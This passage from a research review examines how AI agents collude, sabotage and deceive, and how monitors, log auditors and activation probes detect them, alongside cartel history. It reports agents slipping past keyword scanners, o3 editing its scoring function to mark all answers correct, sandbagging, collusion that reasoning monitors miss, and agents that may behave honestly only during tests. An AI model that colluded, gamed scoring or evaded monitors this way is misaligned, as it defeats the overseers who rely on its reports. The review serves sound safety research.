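Adding the private channel reliably changed what the agents said, raising the message score by 0.51 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31 points, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the change may have been noise. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which Nakamura and colleagues count as collusion in actions. But roughly half of the models could be expected to show some rise by chance even if the channel had no effect on actions, so there is little evidence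 that it changed what most of the agents did.

GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. In a larger follow-up with 50 pairs of runs, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 points (interval 0.07 to 4.30). Nakamura and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they picked the model for its high score in the first test.

The message score may also overstate the change. One of the three scoring guides that GPT-5.4 used lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so a private channel could raise the score by itself. In one sample message from the private channel, an agent only proposes that the two avoid doing the same job. Human readers didn't fully agree about such messages. Three annotators rated 36 transcripts, and the rank correlation between GPT-5.4's scores and the annotators' median was 0.67 with the simplest guide and around 0.4 with the other two. It was not statistically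 clear whether GPT-5.4 agreed with two of the annotators more or less than the third annotator did.

When the instructions told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. Some agents still colluded only in words. Two Kimi K2 agents planned together but then passed up better jobs that were available, even when they chose first. A monitor that reads only messages would flag this pair even though it gained little. The same monitor would miss agents that benefit at the others' expense without saying anything suspicious.

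Watching only the group's results doesn't reveal defectors either. In a simulated hospital, Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions of agents to benefit themselves while keeping the total score unchanged. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage, while the group's regret stayed close to that of honest runs. Coalitions of ordinary departments were less successful because they controlled less.

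The colluders influenced others most reliably by giving false advice that sounded helpful. Claiming authority or trading favours sometimes backfired, because the colluders ended up competing for the same job. Auditing the private channel and checking claims against shared records each reduced collusion significantly. In the warehouse example, A could have avoided most of its loss by checking whether C had really signed up to count the stock.

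Nakamura and colleagues knew which agents might be colluding because they had chosen the pair. An auditor with 100 agents and no suspect would have to consider 4,950 pairs, some of which would have a large advantage by luck. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra conversation.

### Agents that look for a saboteur

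In other experiments, the agents themselves had to find the defector. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes an experiment in the AI Village, a project in which language-model agents work together with their own computers, internet access and a group chat. Twelve agents built a role-playing game. Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day and tried to slip a recognisable reference to an egg into the game without the others noticing. The agents could call four meetings a day and vote out a suspect until the next day.

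The other agents caught Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They failed to catch Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both succeeded only on their second try. The agents had written scanners that searched new code for words related to eggs, and Opus 4.6 got past them by drawing an egg shape instead. Automated checks have a well-known weakness, which is that a saboteur that knows what a scanner looks for can choose something else.

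The agents also convicted GPT-5, which was never a saboteur during the game. GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the others suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have found the word "egg" in the pattern of blank spaces in one of GPT-5's scripts. Every other agent voted with DeepSeek, and GPT-5 apologised.

With a six-sided die, an agent has a one-in-six chance of being a saboteur. Guilt is therefore more likely than innocence only if the evidence is more than five times as likely to come from a saboteur as from an innocent agent. A technical fault and a pattern in blank space were much weaker evidence than that. The unanimous vote added little because the other agents endorsed DeepSeek's claim without contributing separate evidence.

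Tekofsky reports that less capable models often made mistakes that looked like sabotage to the other agents. For example, Gemini 2.5 mishandled a code review, and DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated a dice roll. Haiku 4.5 announced its sabotage plan in the group chat.

Unlike the agents in the AI Village, who knew that there might be a saboteur, the team described in the essay *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* had no warning. Six copies of GPT-5.1-codex-mini ran a study of random networks for what they believed was a scientific publication. One was the coordinator, and the other five were randomly assigned in each run to serve as an auditor, three simulation leads and an analyst. In six runs, one agent received secret instructions that would distort the results, and another five runs without these instructions served as controls.

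The saboteur had refused direct instructions to commit fraud, so the experimenter presented the distortions as strict scientific standards and warned it to distrust the team. It was therefore closer to an agent with a mistaken view of the rules than to a liar. What happened next depended on its role:

- **As a simulation lead**, it corrupted the raw data, and the others noticed. In one run, the auditor found the problem by reading the code before it had produced anything. The coordinator demanded a correction six times, the saboteur refused, and the team submitted an incomplete study. In another run, the coordinator and the saboteur wrote competing scripts to overwrite each other's work.
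- **As the analyst**, it left the raw data alone and divided every result by a number that made no scientific sense. The auditor objected that this step was undocumented. The saboteur documented it, and the auditor approved it.
- **As the auditor**, it used its authority to change the other agents' code. They reversed the changes, but it made them again at least six times, and the corrupted version was the final one.

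The team usually detected the distortion but couldn't always do anything about it. The auditor failed in a different way when it approved the analyst's work, because it checked whether the saboteur had followed procedure instead of whether the method made sense. The essay suggests that the auditor's instructions may explain this.

Both studies are small, so they can show that something is possible, such as a unanimous vote against an innocent agent, but not how often it happens. Catching four of six saboteurs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 22% to 96%, and even that range assumes the six attempts were independent. They weren't, because the agents learned from one another. With roles assigned at random, the saboteur would be the auditor in an average of 1.2 of the six runs, so the most worrying result in the traitor study may rest on a single run. The essay also gives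 no count of false accusations in its control runs.

### AI auditors that read logs

AI models that read agents' logs after the fact have been tested on larger samples. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) uses MALT, a collection of logs made by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Human reviewers had labelled which agents misbehaved while working on METR's test tasks. Hall and Thompson asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to find the same cases.

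The two main kinds of misconduct in the logs are reward hacking, which means cheating on how a task is scored, and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. In one case of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program to solve contest problems, and it edited the scoring function to mark every answer as correct. All the auditors caught this. At a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent logs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

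The sandbagging result may not carry over to agents that hide their abilities without being told to. Researchers created most of the examples by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then removing references to the instruction from its written reasoning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which one team trained five models, some of which underperformed only under certain conditions. A second team could examine the models' behaviour and internals and train them further, but it couldn't reliably tell which ones were sandbagging.

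AI auditors can also be too willing to believe what they read. Hall and Thompson cite METR, which used AI models to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts from one incident and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The auditor in the traitor study made a similar mistake when it accepted a distortion because the saboteur had documented it.

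Cheating a partner differs somewhat from both kinds of misconduct in these logs. An agent that edits its own scoring function leaves the evidence in its log, but when B orders 20 extra crates, the log may show an ordinary order. An auditor would have to know about B's agreement with A to see anything wrong.

### Why most flagged agents may be innocent

Suppose a platform has 1,000 agents, of which 10 are defectors. Its detector has a sensitivity of 98%, meaning that it flags 98% of defectors, and a false-positive rate of 5%. It will flag 9.8 defectors on average. It will also flag 5% of the 990 innocent agents, or 49.5. The probability that a flagged agent is a defector is therefore

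$$\frac{9.8}{9.8 + 49.5} \approx 0.17.$$

Of about 59 flagged agents, only about 10 have defected. The detector is the same whether defectors are rare or common, but the meaning of a flag changes completely:

| Defectors among 1,000 agents | Defectors flagged | Innocent agents flagged | Share of flagged agents that defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 100 | 98 | 45 | 69% |
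| 500 | 490 | 25 | 95% |

A detector can therefore look very precise in a test where half the examples are defectors and still be wrong about most of the agents it flags in a real market. Raising the alarm threshold would flag fewer innocent agents but miss more defectors. Hall and Thompson conclude that false alarms make the models they tested unsuitable where catching nearly every case is essential, but that the models are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

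Such an estimate is possible because the false alarms are predictable in bulk. If 5.93% of agents trigger the alarm, and the platform knows the two error rates, it can estimate that

$$\frac{0.0593 - 0.05}{0.98 - 0.05} = 1\%$$

of them are defectors, without knowing which ones. But small mistakes in the error rates matter a great deal here. If the true false-positive rate were 6%, the same calculation would give 2.1%, more than twice the real figure. The platform would also need many more than 1,000 logs, because the number of false alarms in a group of that size typically varies by about seven from chance alone.

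### Automatic penalties and a second check

If every flagged agent were punished automatically, five out of six of those punished would be innocent. Whether that is acceptable depends on the penalty. By the earlier calculation for forfeitable bonds, a fine of 1.08 points would be enough to deter defection with this detector. An honest agent would then lose only about 0.05 points a round on average, far less than the one point it gains from mutual cooperation.

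A permanent ban after a single alarm is much harder to justify. If the platform checked every agent weekly and its errors were independent, it would flag 64% of honest agents at least once within 20 weeks, and so ban most of the agents it wanted to protect. The response to a single alarm should therefore be small or temporary, as the theory of noisy signals also suggests.

For anything more severe, the platform can check the flagged agents again. If a second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will flag an average of 9.6 defectors and 2.5 innocent agents, so about 80% of the agents flagged twice will be defectors. The second check covers only 59 agents instead of 1,000, so the platform can use a slower, more thorough method, such as asking the supplier for its delivery records. But requiring both checks to agree misses more defectors. If each check independently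 catches 80% of sandbagging, both will catch only 64%.

As with monitors that vote, adding a second detector helps less if both detectors make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the first detector's false alarms come from a misunderstanding that the second shares. About 26 innocent agents would then fail both checks, and only 27% of the agents flagged twice would be defectors.

Human reviewers can lose their independence too. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI of how AI companies supervise their own coding agents. The agents submit code with an explanation of what they did and why, and reviewers who read the explanation tend to accept the stated intent. The agents also write tests and documentation that reviewers later use to judge what is normal, so the tests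 can miss the same problems the agents missed. A second reviewer should therefore look at the code or the order before reading the agent's explanation or the first reviewer's verdict.

An agent may also respond to more frequent checks by hiding its actions better. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* reports on an October 2026 working paper by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden, who model an agent that can break a rule and then work to conceal it. More frequent audits deter some violations, but they give agents that still break the rules more reason to hide what they did. A platform that finds fewer violations after auditing more often therefore can't be sure that fewer are taking place.

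In Gans and Holden's model, even infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent if the penalty is large enough, the agent can't find out in advance which actions the auditor will check, and evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it. If the agent can easily erase all the evidence, a larger penalty doesn't guarantee detection. So checking B's log a second time is of little use if B can edit it, but the supplier's delivery records would still show 70 crates.

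## Experiments on reading an agent's reasoning and internal activations

If B plans to over-order next week, its past orders will look normal and its messages to A may be friendly. Any evidence of the plan is still in B's written reasoning or its activations, the numbers it uses to produce each word. Researchers have tried to detect collusion from both. Neither is normally addressed to anyone, unlike B's answers to A, although B does compose its reasoning.

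These sources also differ in who can see them. B's hospital might rent a closed model from a provider or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines.

| | A | B's hospital, renting a closed model | The closed model's provider | B's hospital, running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B's messages to A** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **B's reasoning text** | No | In full or as a summary, depending on the provider | Yes | Yes |
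| **B's activations** | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A can therefore see only the messages, unless B's hospital or the provider passes on the rest. B's hospital has little reason to do that if B is cheating.

### Market agents under surveillance

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, describes experiments in which two copies of a small reasoning model (a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents could not talk to each other, but each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. Each unit cost $1 to make. Two competing firms would each charge about $1.47, while firms that set prices jointly to maximise profit would charge about $1.93.

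The experimenters measured collusion by the share of the possible extra profit that the firms obtained:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

Here π̄ is the average profit per firm, πᴺ the profit under competition and πᴹ the profit under joint pricing. Agents instructed only to maximise long-run profit earned 27.36 per round, compared with 22.30 under competition and 33.75 under joint pricing, so Δ was 5.06/11.45, or 0.44. The paper calls this tacit collusion because the firms kept prices high without agreeing to.

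The experimenters then told some agents that the government was monitoring their behaviour, their thoughts or both. They gave each agent's reasoning to the same 7-billion-parameter model, asked it whether that agent was colluding, and recorded the probability that it would answer "Yes".

| Instructions | Δ with no warning | Δ, behaviour monitored | Δ, thoughts monitored | Δ, both monitored | Judge's probability of "Yes" |
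|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 34–35% |
| The same, with a hint that cooperating on prices pays | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.32 | about 36% |
| The same, with an order to collude | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 42–43% |

Surprisingly, when the agents with the hint learned that someone was monitoring their thoughts (second row), Δ almost doubled, from 0.32 to 0.62, but the judge's probability barely changed, from 35.8% to 35.9%. These agents colluded about as profitably as agents ordered to collude, although their reasoning looked much less suspicious.

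The evidence is too weak to show that monitoring an agent's thoughts makes it collude more, because this effect is the largest of nine comparisons and vanished when the warning also mentioned behaviour. The table better supports the narrower claim that the judge's suspicion doesn't track profits. The judge did react to an explicit order to collude, perhaps because the agents repeated the order in their reasoning.

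In another experiment, the researchers changed the agents' behaviour by altering the model's activations, a technique called steering. They found the moments in earlier games that did most to raise or lower future profits, and computed the average difference between the activations in the two groups. They then added multiples of this difference to the activations while the agents reasoned in new games. Steering moved Δ from 0.01 at one extreme to 0.78 at the other, while the judge's probability stayed between 32% and 34%. The position paper concludes that the reasoning text was never a reliable indicator of how the agents set their prices.

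Its data suggest a weaker conclusion. The researchers also asked seven models to rate the reasoning for collusion from 1 to 10, and some ratings varied with behaviour, but in the wrong direction. Llama-3.3-70B gave the most competitive agents an average of 7.6 and the most collusive ones 3.2. The text must therefore have contained some information about the agents' behaviour, which the judge misread. A judge might do better if given examples of reasoning labelled with the agents' behaviour.

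Part of the difficulty is that the same thought can fit either kind of behaviour. For example, a judge found the line "the best strategy is to match the competitor's price" suspicious. A firm that matches every price rise helps keep prices high, but one that matches every price cut is competing.

The results may also not carry over to stronger models. When the instructions told the small model to avoid collusion, it charged $1.90 on average and priced so erratically that the firms earned less and customers paid more. GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction, and its Δ fell from 0.20 to zero. The position paper gives no ratings of GPT-5.4's reasoning, so the evidence for a mismatch between reasoning and behaviour comes only from smaller models.

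Other research suggests that reasoning text is informative but incomplete. Models sometimes leave out considerations that demonstrably changed their answers, and training that penalises suspicious reasoning can teach a model to stop writing it down while it continues to misbehave. But agents with no reason to hide their misconduct often describe it openly. Finding a plan to cheat in B's reasoning would therefore be fairly strong evidence that B intends to cheat, but finding no plan would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

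### How researchers train a probe

Rose and colleagues read the agents' activations rather than their text. They built NARCBench, a set of tasks for testing collusion detectors, and HELIOS, a statistical framework for combining evidence from several agents.

The training material consists of 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, including medicine, law and finance. In each, four agents discuss two options and vote. The researchers ran every scenario twice, once with four honest agents and once with two of the four agreeing in private beforehand to push for a particular option. In one scenario, a hospital committee decides which of two patients gets a liver transplant. The colluders have instructions to favour the patient preferred by the hospital's largest financial donor and to keep the donor out of the discussion.

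The researchers then trained a probe in four steps:

1. They discarded runs in which the colluders hadn't both voted for their assigned option or hadn't visibly coordinated. This left 36 of the 50 collusive runs.
2. They recorded each agent's activations at the end of its public messages, at five layers in the middle of the network, and labelled them "colluder" or "honest".
3. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find a weight for each number in the activations, so that the weighted sum would tend to be high for colluders and low for honest agents.
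4. To score a new agent, they computed the same weighted sum, s = z · d, where z is the agent's list of activations and d the list of weights.

A high score means that the agent's internal state resembles that of the colluders in the training runs, which can happen even if the agent isn't colluding. To guard against accidental clues, the researchers varied the names and the private channels, and gave some honest agents forceful personalities so that the probe couldn't use pushiness to identify colluders. They also trained a control probe to separate two random groups of honest agents, and it did no better than chance.

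The colluders' secret instructions were still in their input when the researchers recorded the activations, so the probe may be detecting that an agent has read an instruction to conspire rather than that it is conspiring. The control probe can't rule this out, because no honest agent had such an instruction. Rose and colleagues attribute the signal to how each agent represents its role.

### Combining scores when the colluders are unknown

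The probe gives one score per agent, but the operator wants to know whether any group is colluding. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, and 100 agents can form about 10³⁰.

If the operator knew which agents might collude and how collusion would change their scores, it could calculate how many times more likely the observed scores are under collusion than under honesty, and raise an alarm if this ratio exceeded a threshold. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test with the same false-positive rate catches more cases.

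When the group is unknown, the operator can calculate the ratio for every possible group and use the largest. The resulting rule depends on how the operator assumes collusion affects scores. Rose and colleagues show that if collusion raises only one agent's score, the rule is equivalent to using the highest score, which they call peak suspicion. If it raises the scores of two agents out of four by the same amount, the rule compares the average of the top two scores with the average of the bottom two, which they call the deception split. Both results assume that scores are independent and follow a bell curve.

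Suppose honest agents' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an operator watching four agents will accept a false alarm in 5% of honest groups. The operator can raise an alarm either when the highest score is above 2.23 or when the average is above 0.82.

| Scores of the four agents | Highest | Average | Which rule raises an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 0.1, −0.3, −0.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | Highest score only |
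| 1.3, 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | Average only |

In the first group, one agent stands out, and averaging dilutes its score with three ordinary ones. In the second, no single score is remarkable, but four moderately high scores are unlikely to occur together by chance. Over many groups, if collusion raises one agent's score by 3, using the highest score detects 79% of cases and using the average detects 44%. If collusion raises all four scores by 1, using the average detects 64% and using the highest score detects 37%. The deception split would be nearly useless when all four scores rise together, because no agent stands out.

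In this example, no test can be best in every case. If all four scores rise equally, Neyman and Pearson's result implies that the average is the best test. If only A's score can rise, the best test uses only that score. For their more general problem, Rose and colleagues claim only that nobody has found a test that is always best and that one probably doesn't exist.

The same trade-off applies over time. An operator should look at an agent's highest score so far if the agent colludes rarely but leaves a strong signal, and at the sum of its scores if it colludes constantly and leaves a faint one.

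### Results on new tasks

Rose and colleagues trained probes for four open-weight models on the committee scenarios, then tested the probes on different tasks without retraining. One task was blackjack, with 20 honest games and 20 in which two of the four agents colluded through public messages that carried a hidden meaning. The table shows each method's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random collusive game above a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

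| Method | What it uses | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | DeepSeek 32B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak suspicion | Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Deception split | Gap between the top two scores and the bottom two | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Asymmetry probe | Average and spread of the scores, and the split | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Sorted concatenation | All agents' activations, in order of score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
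| Activation alignment | Similarity between the agents' activations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The best method for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00, but the researchers could identify it only after seeing the results. An operator has to choose a method in advance, and each of the five fell to 0.77 or lower on at least one model. Activation alignment was nearly perfect for GPT-OSS but mediocre for DeepSeek, and the deception split ranked GPT-OSS's games worse than chance.

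Monitors that read only the messages did badly. Carissa Cullen, who co-leads the project, says in Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game when told to look for suspicious behaviour. When it saw a few examples from the probes' training data, it caught 11 of the 20 collusive games. Language models could tell the collusive games from the others after seeing examples of the kind of hidden message involved, so the text monitors failed mainly because they lacked information about what to look for, which the probes didn't need.

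The other six tasks were harder. They included sabotaging a code review, promoting a stock the colluders had a stake in, and slanting a news story. The best method's AUROC was 0.93 for Llama, 0.88 for Qwen, 0.86 for DeepSeek and 0.72 for GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS produced no usable collusive runs in three of the tasks, because it either refused or didn't collude as instructed.

A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds needed when colluders are rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best method caught only 38% of Llama's collusive runs on these six tasks, though it caught all the collusive runs in the blackjack game. These figures are rough because 20 honest games are too few to measure a 1% false-positive rate. A detector that raised no false alarms in 20 games could still have a false-positive rate as high as 14%.

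Detection was also harder in larger groups. When the researchers put two colluders among eight Qwen agents, the AUROC of peak suspicion on the six tasks fell from 0.84 with four agents to 0.51. With more honest agents, one of them is more likely to get a high score by accident. Sorted concatenation did best, at 0.64. In the blackjack game, all five methods remained almost perfect.

Rose and colleagues propose accumulating evidence over many interactions. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 38% of interactions when a group is colluding and 1% when it isn't. The operator starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.38/0.01 = 38 after every alarm and by 0.62/0.99 ≈ 0.63 after every interaction without one, and concludes that the group is colluding if the score reaches 100. Two alarms in the first seven interactions are enough, and 81% of colluding groups would set off at least that many. For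 an honest group, the score has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the operator watches.

This guarantee holds only if each new interaction has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, whatever happened before. If something harmless about a group sets off the detector once, it may do so every time, and the operator would then soon be almost certain of the wrong conclusion. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested the procedure on their agents.

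### Collusion without instructions

In all of these tasks, the colluders were told to collude. Rose and colleagues also tested the Qwen probes in an environment designed by Shi and colleagues, where agents can collude without being told to. Two agents repeatedly judge each other's work, but a bug limits the length of their messages. Neither receives enough information to check the other's work properly, but sometimes they approve it anyway. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive.

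| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sorted concatenation | 0.73 |
| Activation alignment | 0.64 |
| Deception split | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry probe | 0.50 |
| Peak suspicion | 0.49 |

The three methods that performed at chance level rely entirely on the probe's scores, while the two that did better also use the agents' full activations. It seems that the pattern the probe learned from agents ordered to conspire is mostly absent here, although something else in the activations still differs between the two kinds of round.

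Reading the agents' text would have helped even less, since in this environment they mentioned the collusion in only 2 of the 229 rounds, by Claude Sonnet 5's count. One possible reason is that there was often no plan to write down. Rose and colleagues counted a round as collusive if at least one agent colluded, and they say further work must establish whether the agents did so deliberately or just showed poor judgement. If B approves A's work because B is careless, neither a probe for deception nor a search for incriminating messages should find anything. The experiment therefore can't show how well either method would detect a conspiracy that the agents had formed by themselves.

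### Agents that know about the monitoring

An agent that knows about a probe might behave differently, or its activations might change even if its behaviour doesn't. When Rose and colleagues told Qwen agents that they were being evaluated, the agents still colluded. Averaged over the blackjack game and the six other tasks, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.82 for the deception split and from 0.86 to 0.83 for peak suspicion, but rose from 0.55 to 0.66 for activation alignment.

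Das and colleagues likewise found that awareness harmed detection at a fixed threshold more than it harmed the ranking of scores, as measured by AUROC. This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while whether a score triggers an alarm depends on its value.

Suppose honest agents score 0 on average and colluders score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives and catches 75% of colluders. Now suppose awareness of the monitoring lowers every agent's score by 1.5. Colluders still score 3 points more than honest agents on average, so the AUROC stays at 0.98, but the old threshold catches only 20% of colluders.

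The operator could restore the original performance by lowering the threshold by 1.5, if it had measured the scores of honest agents that also knew about the monitoring. It would have to recalibrate whenever the agents learned something new about how it monitored them. Recalibration wouldn't help if colluders learned to lower only their own scores. Rose and colleagues expect that colluders might try to suppress the signal, but they leave thorough tests of this to future work.

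Awareness also matters for tests run before an agent is deployed. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring pricing agents to pass tests of their actual behaviour. An agent might recognise such a test and compete honestly only until it ended, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions during official tests. The paper suggests using probes to check whether a model treats the situation as a test and, if it does, steering it away from doing so. The probes would also need validating, since they too could fail on situations unlike their training data.

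### Agents from different companies

HELIOS, as tested, needs the activations of every agent in the group. A company that runs all of its own agents can provide them, and so can a safety tester with pre-release access to a model. A provider can also run probes on its closed models without showing its customers the results. But if A and B run on models from two providers, neither provider can see both agents' activations.

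Each hospital could run a probe on its own agent and share only the score, but B's hospital could then invent B's score. Attestation could verify the probe and the model, but it would not cover orders that the hospital placed some other way.

Exchanging scores would also restrict the choice of methods. Each probe works only with the model it was trained on, so a score of 2 from A's probe may not mean the same as a 2 from B's until someone puts them on a common scale. Activation alignment compares the agents' activations directly, which makes little sense if their models use different internal representations. Sorted concatenation would need training on that particular combination of models and would require the hospitals to share much more than a score. The three methods that could most easily work across companies are therefore the ones that performed at chance on collusion without instructions.

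## Evidence from human cartels and from deployed AI agents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers told some of the agents to misbehave, and nobody lost real money. Members of a cartel have strong reasons to cheat one another and to catch cheats, and economists have unusually good records of how members of two cartels did both.

### The railways' price wars

In the 1880s, the railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast ran a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee. The cartel operated openly, because Congress didn't pass the first federal antitrust law until 1890. The railways agreed on a rate and gave each member a share of the traffic. Any member could win extra traffic by secretly offering shippers a discount, but the committee circulated weekly shipment figures, so the others could see if a member carried more than its share. A member could also exceed its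 share by chance, so the figures were a noisy public signal of cheating.

In *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983), the economist Robert Porter used a statistical model to sort 328 weeks of this cartel's data into weeks of cooperation and weeks of price war, and compared the result with press reports from the time. Cooperation repeatedly broke down and resumed, most often in 1881, 1884 and 1885. In cooperative weeks, prices were about two thirds higher and the railways carried about a third less grain, so their revenue was roughly 11% higher.

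This is the pattern that Green and Porter's model predicts for a working cartel. Glenn Ellison re-examined the data in 1994 and also preferred their explanation to the main alternative, in which price wars break out when demand is high. But the punishments were expensive, since according to press reports the railways spent more than a third of the weeks in price wars. It is also hard to tell from prices and shipments whether a railway had cheated before each war, because new railways entered the market in these years and upset the agreed shares.

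### The sugar refiners' meetings

The Sugar Institute, a trade association of American cane sugar refiners, handled suspicion differently. It operated from the end of 1927 until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936. In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), David Genesove and Wallace Mullin used notes from its weekly meetings to reconstruct what members said to one another.

The Institute's members agreed to announce their prices and terms publicly and to sell only on those terms, but the Institute didn't set prices or output. Members also standardised their business practices to make hidden discounts easier to notice. At the meetings they decided how the rules applied to new situations, explained unusual moves in advance so nobody would mistake them for cheating, and investigated accusations. An accused refiner could answer the charge before the others retaliated.

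Some refiners cheated, unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model. The others limited their retaliation, and the agreement survived. Genesove and Mullin attribute some of this restraint to the refiners' contracts with their selling agents, so patience and good communication don't fully explain it.

If A and B behaved like the railways, A's short delivery would lead both to over-order for several weeks. If they behaved like the refiners, A would first ask B and the supplier what had happened, and B could mention the emergency ward. The second approach wastes less, but it requires a way to check the accused agent's explanation and rules clear enough to make violations recognisable.

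The comparison with AI agents has limits. Both cartels had a small number of members that dealt with each other for years and couldn't return under a new name. Both are well documented because one was legal and the other ended up in court. Undiscovered cartels may have worked differently.

### Rewarding the first to confess

Competition authorities can exploit the distrust among cartel members. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess and provide evidence escapes punishment, and later ones get smaller reductions or none. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a European truck cartel. MAN, one of the manufacturers, revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco received reductions that depended on when and how much they cooperated, and the European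 Commission's fines in 2016 came to €2.93 billion.

It is hard to measure how well leniency programmes work because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. Nathan Miller found in 2009 that cartel discoveries in the United States rose soon after the government strengthened its leniency policy in 1993, and later fell below their level before the change. We would expect this pattern if the policy first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones.

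Suppose A and B secretly agree to buy all the gloves every week and keep the third hospital out. If neither reports, each expects to make another 5 points but has a 10% chance of being caught and fined 10, so staying silent is worth 4 points on average. If only one reports, it pays no fine but loses the future profit, while its partner pays 10. If both report, each has an even chance of being first and avoiding the fine.

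| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 4, 4 | −10, 0 |
| **A reports** | 0, −10 | −5, −5 |

A should stay silent if it thinks there is at least a 5/9 (about 56%) chance that B will too, and report otherwise. Without leniency, a reporter would also pay the fine, so A could never gain by reporting.

Immunity alone doesn't create the prisoner's dilemma that Idowu and colleagues attribute to leniency, because mutual silence is still an equilibrium here. The authority would also have to pay the first reporter a bounty of more than 4 points, or have a more than 50% chance of finding the ring on its own. Immunity may be especially weak against two copies of the same model, since each could have good reason to expect the other to make the same choice.

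### What would reward or punish an agent

Idowu and colleagues propose that a platform give immunity to the first agent that departs from a collusive pattern and hands over its logs. The platform could also pay bounties for verified reports by other agents, or run observer agents that only look for collusion. It could penalize an agent by lowering its reward during training, taking away some of its tools, limiting whom it deals with, or banning it. They suggest increasing the penalty when violations are repeated or the evidence is stronger, which fits the refiners' experience better than the railways'.

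They also describe a method by Banerjee (2023) that rewards actions instead of reports. Colluding sellers keep prices high because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. Under Banerjee's rule, the platform compensates the first seller that cuts its price if the others respond by cutting theirs. The threat of retaliation then no longer deters price cuts, and if the sellers understand this, they return to competitive prices without the platform paying anything. A platform that applied the rule would need to prevent sellers from staging price wars to collect the compensation.

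Colluders could abuse bounties in a similar way, by taking turns to report each other. If the bounty is 5 points and the fine is 10, the pair loses 5 points with each report, so it gains overall only if it has already made more than that from colluding. But if the reported agent can disappear without paying, the pair gains 5 points each time, so the platform would have to hold enough to cover the fine in advance.

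How a reward would affect an agent built on a language model is less clear. A program still learning from rewards will change its behaviour if the platform changes them. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica and colleagues in which learning programs set prices on competing platforms. A large enough penalty for charging more than the market average reduced collusion almost to zero. A language-model agent that has finished training doesn't learn from a bounty in this way. It may act on the bounty if its instructions mention it, but its operator writes those instructions and may be profiting from the collusion. In practice, leniency would therefore have to appeal to the operator, or developers would have to train agents to report collusion.

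Liability for collusion by AI agents is unresolved. Idowu and colleagues write that investigators can trace a human cartel's decisions to particular people, but can rarely tell which part of a model's training produced collusion. They worry about penalising companies for behaviour the companies never programmed, and note that a developer could slightly alter a banned model and release it as a new one. Operators are easier to hold responsible because they have assets and a lasting identity. But an operator that didn't know about the collusion would have nothing to confess, and neither would an agent that had learned to keep prices high without representing this as collusion.

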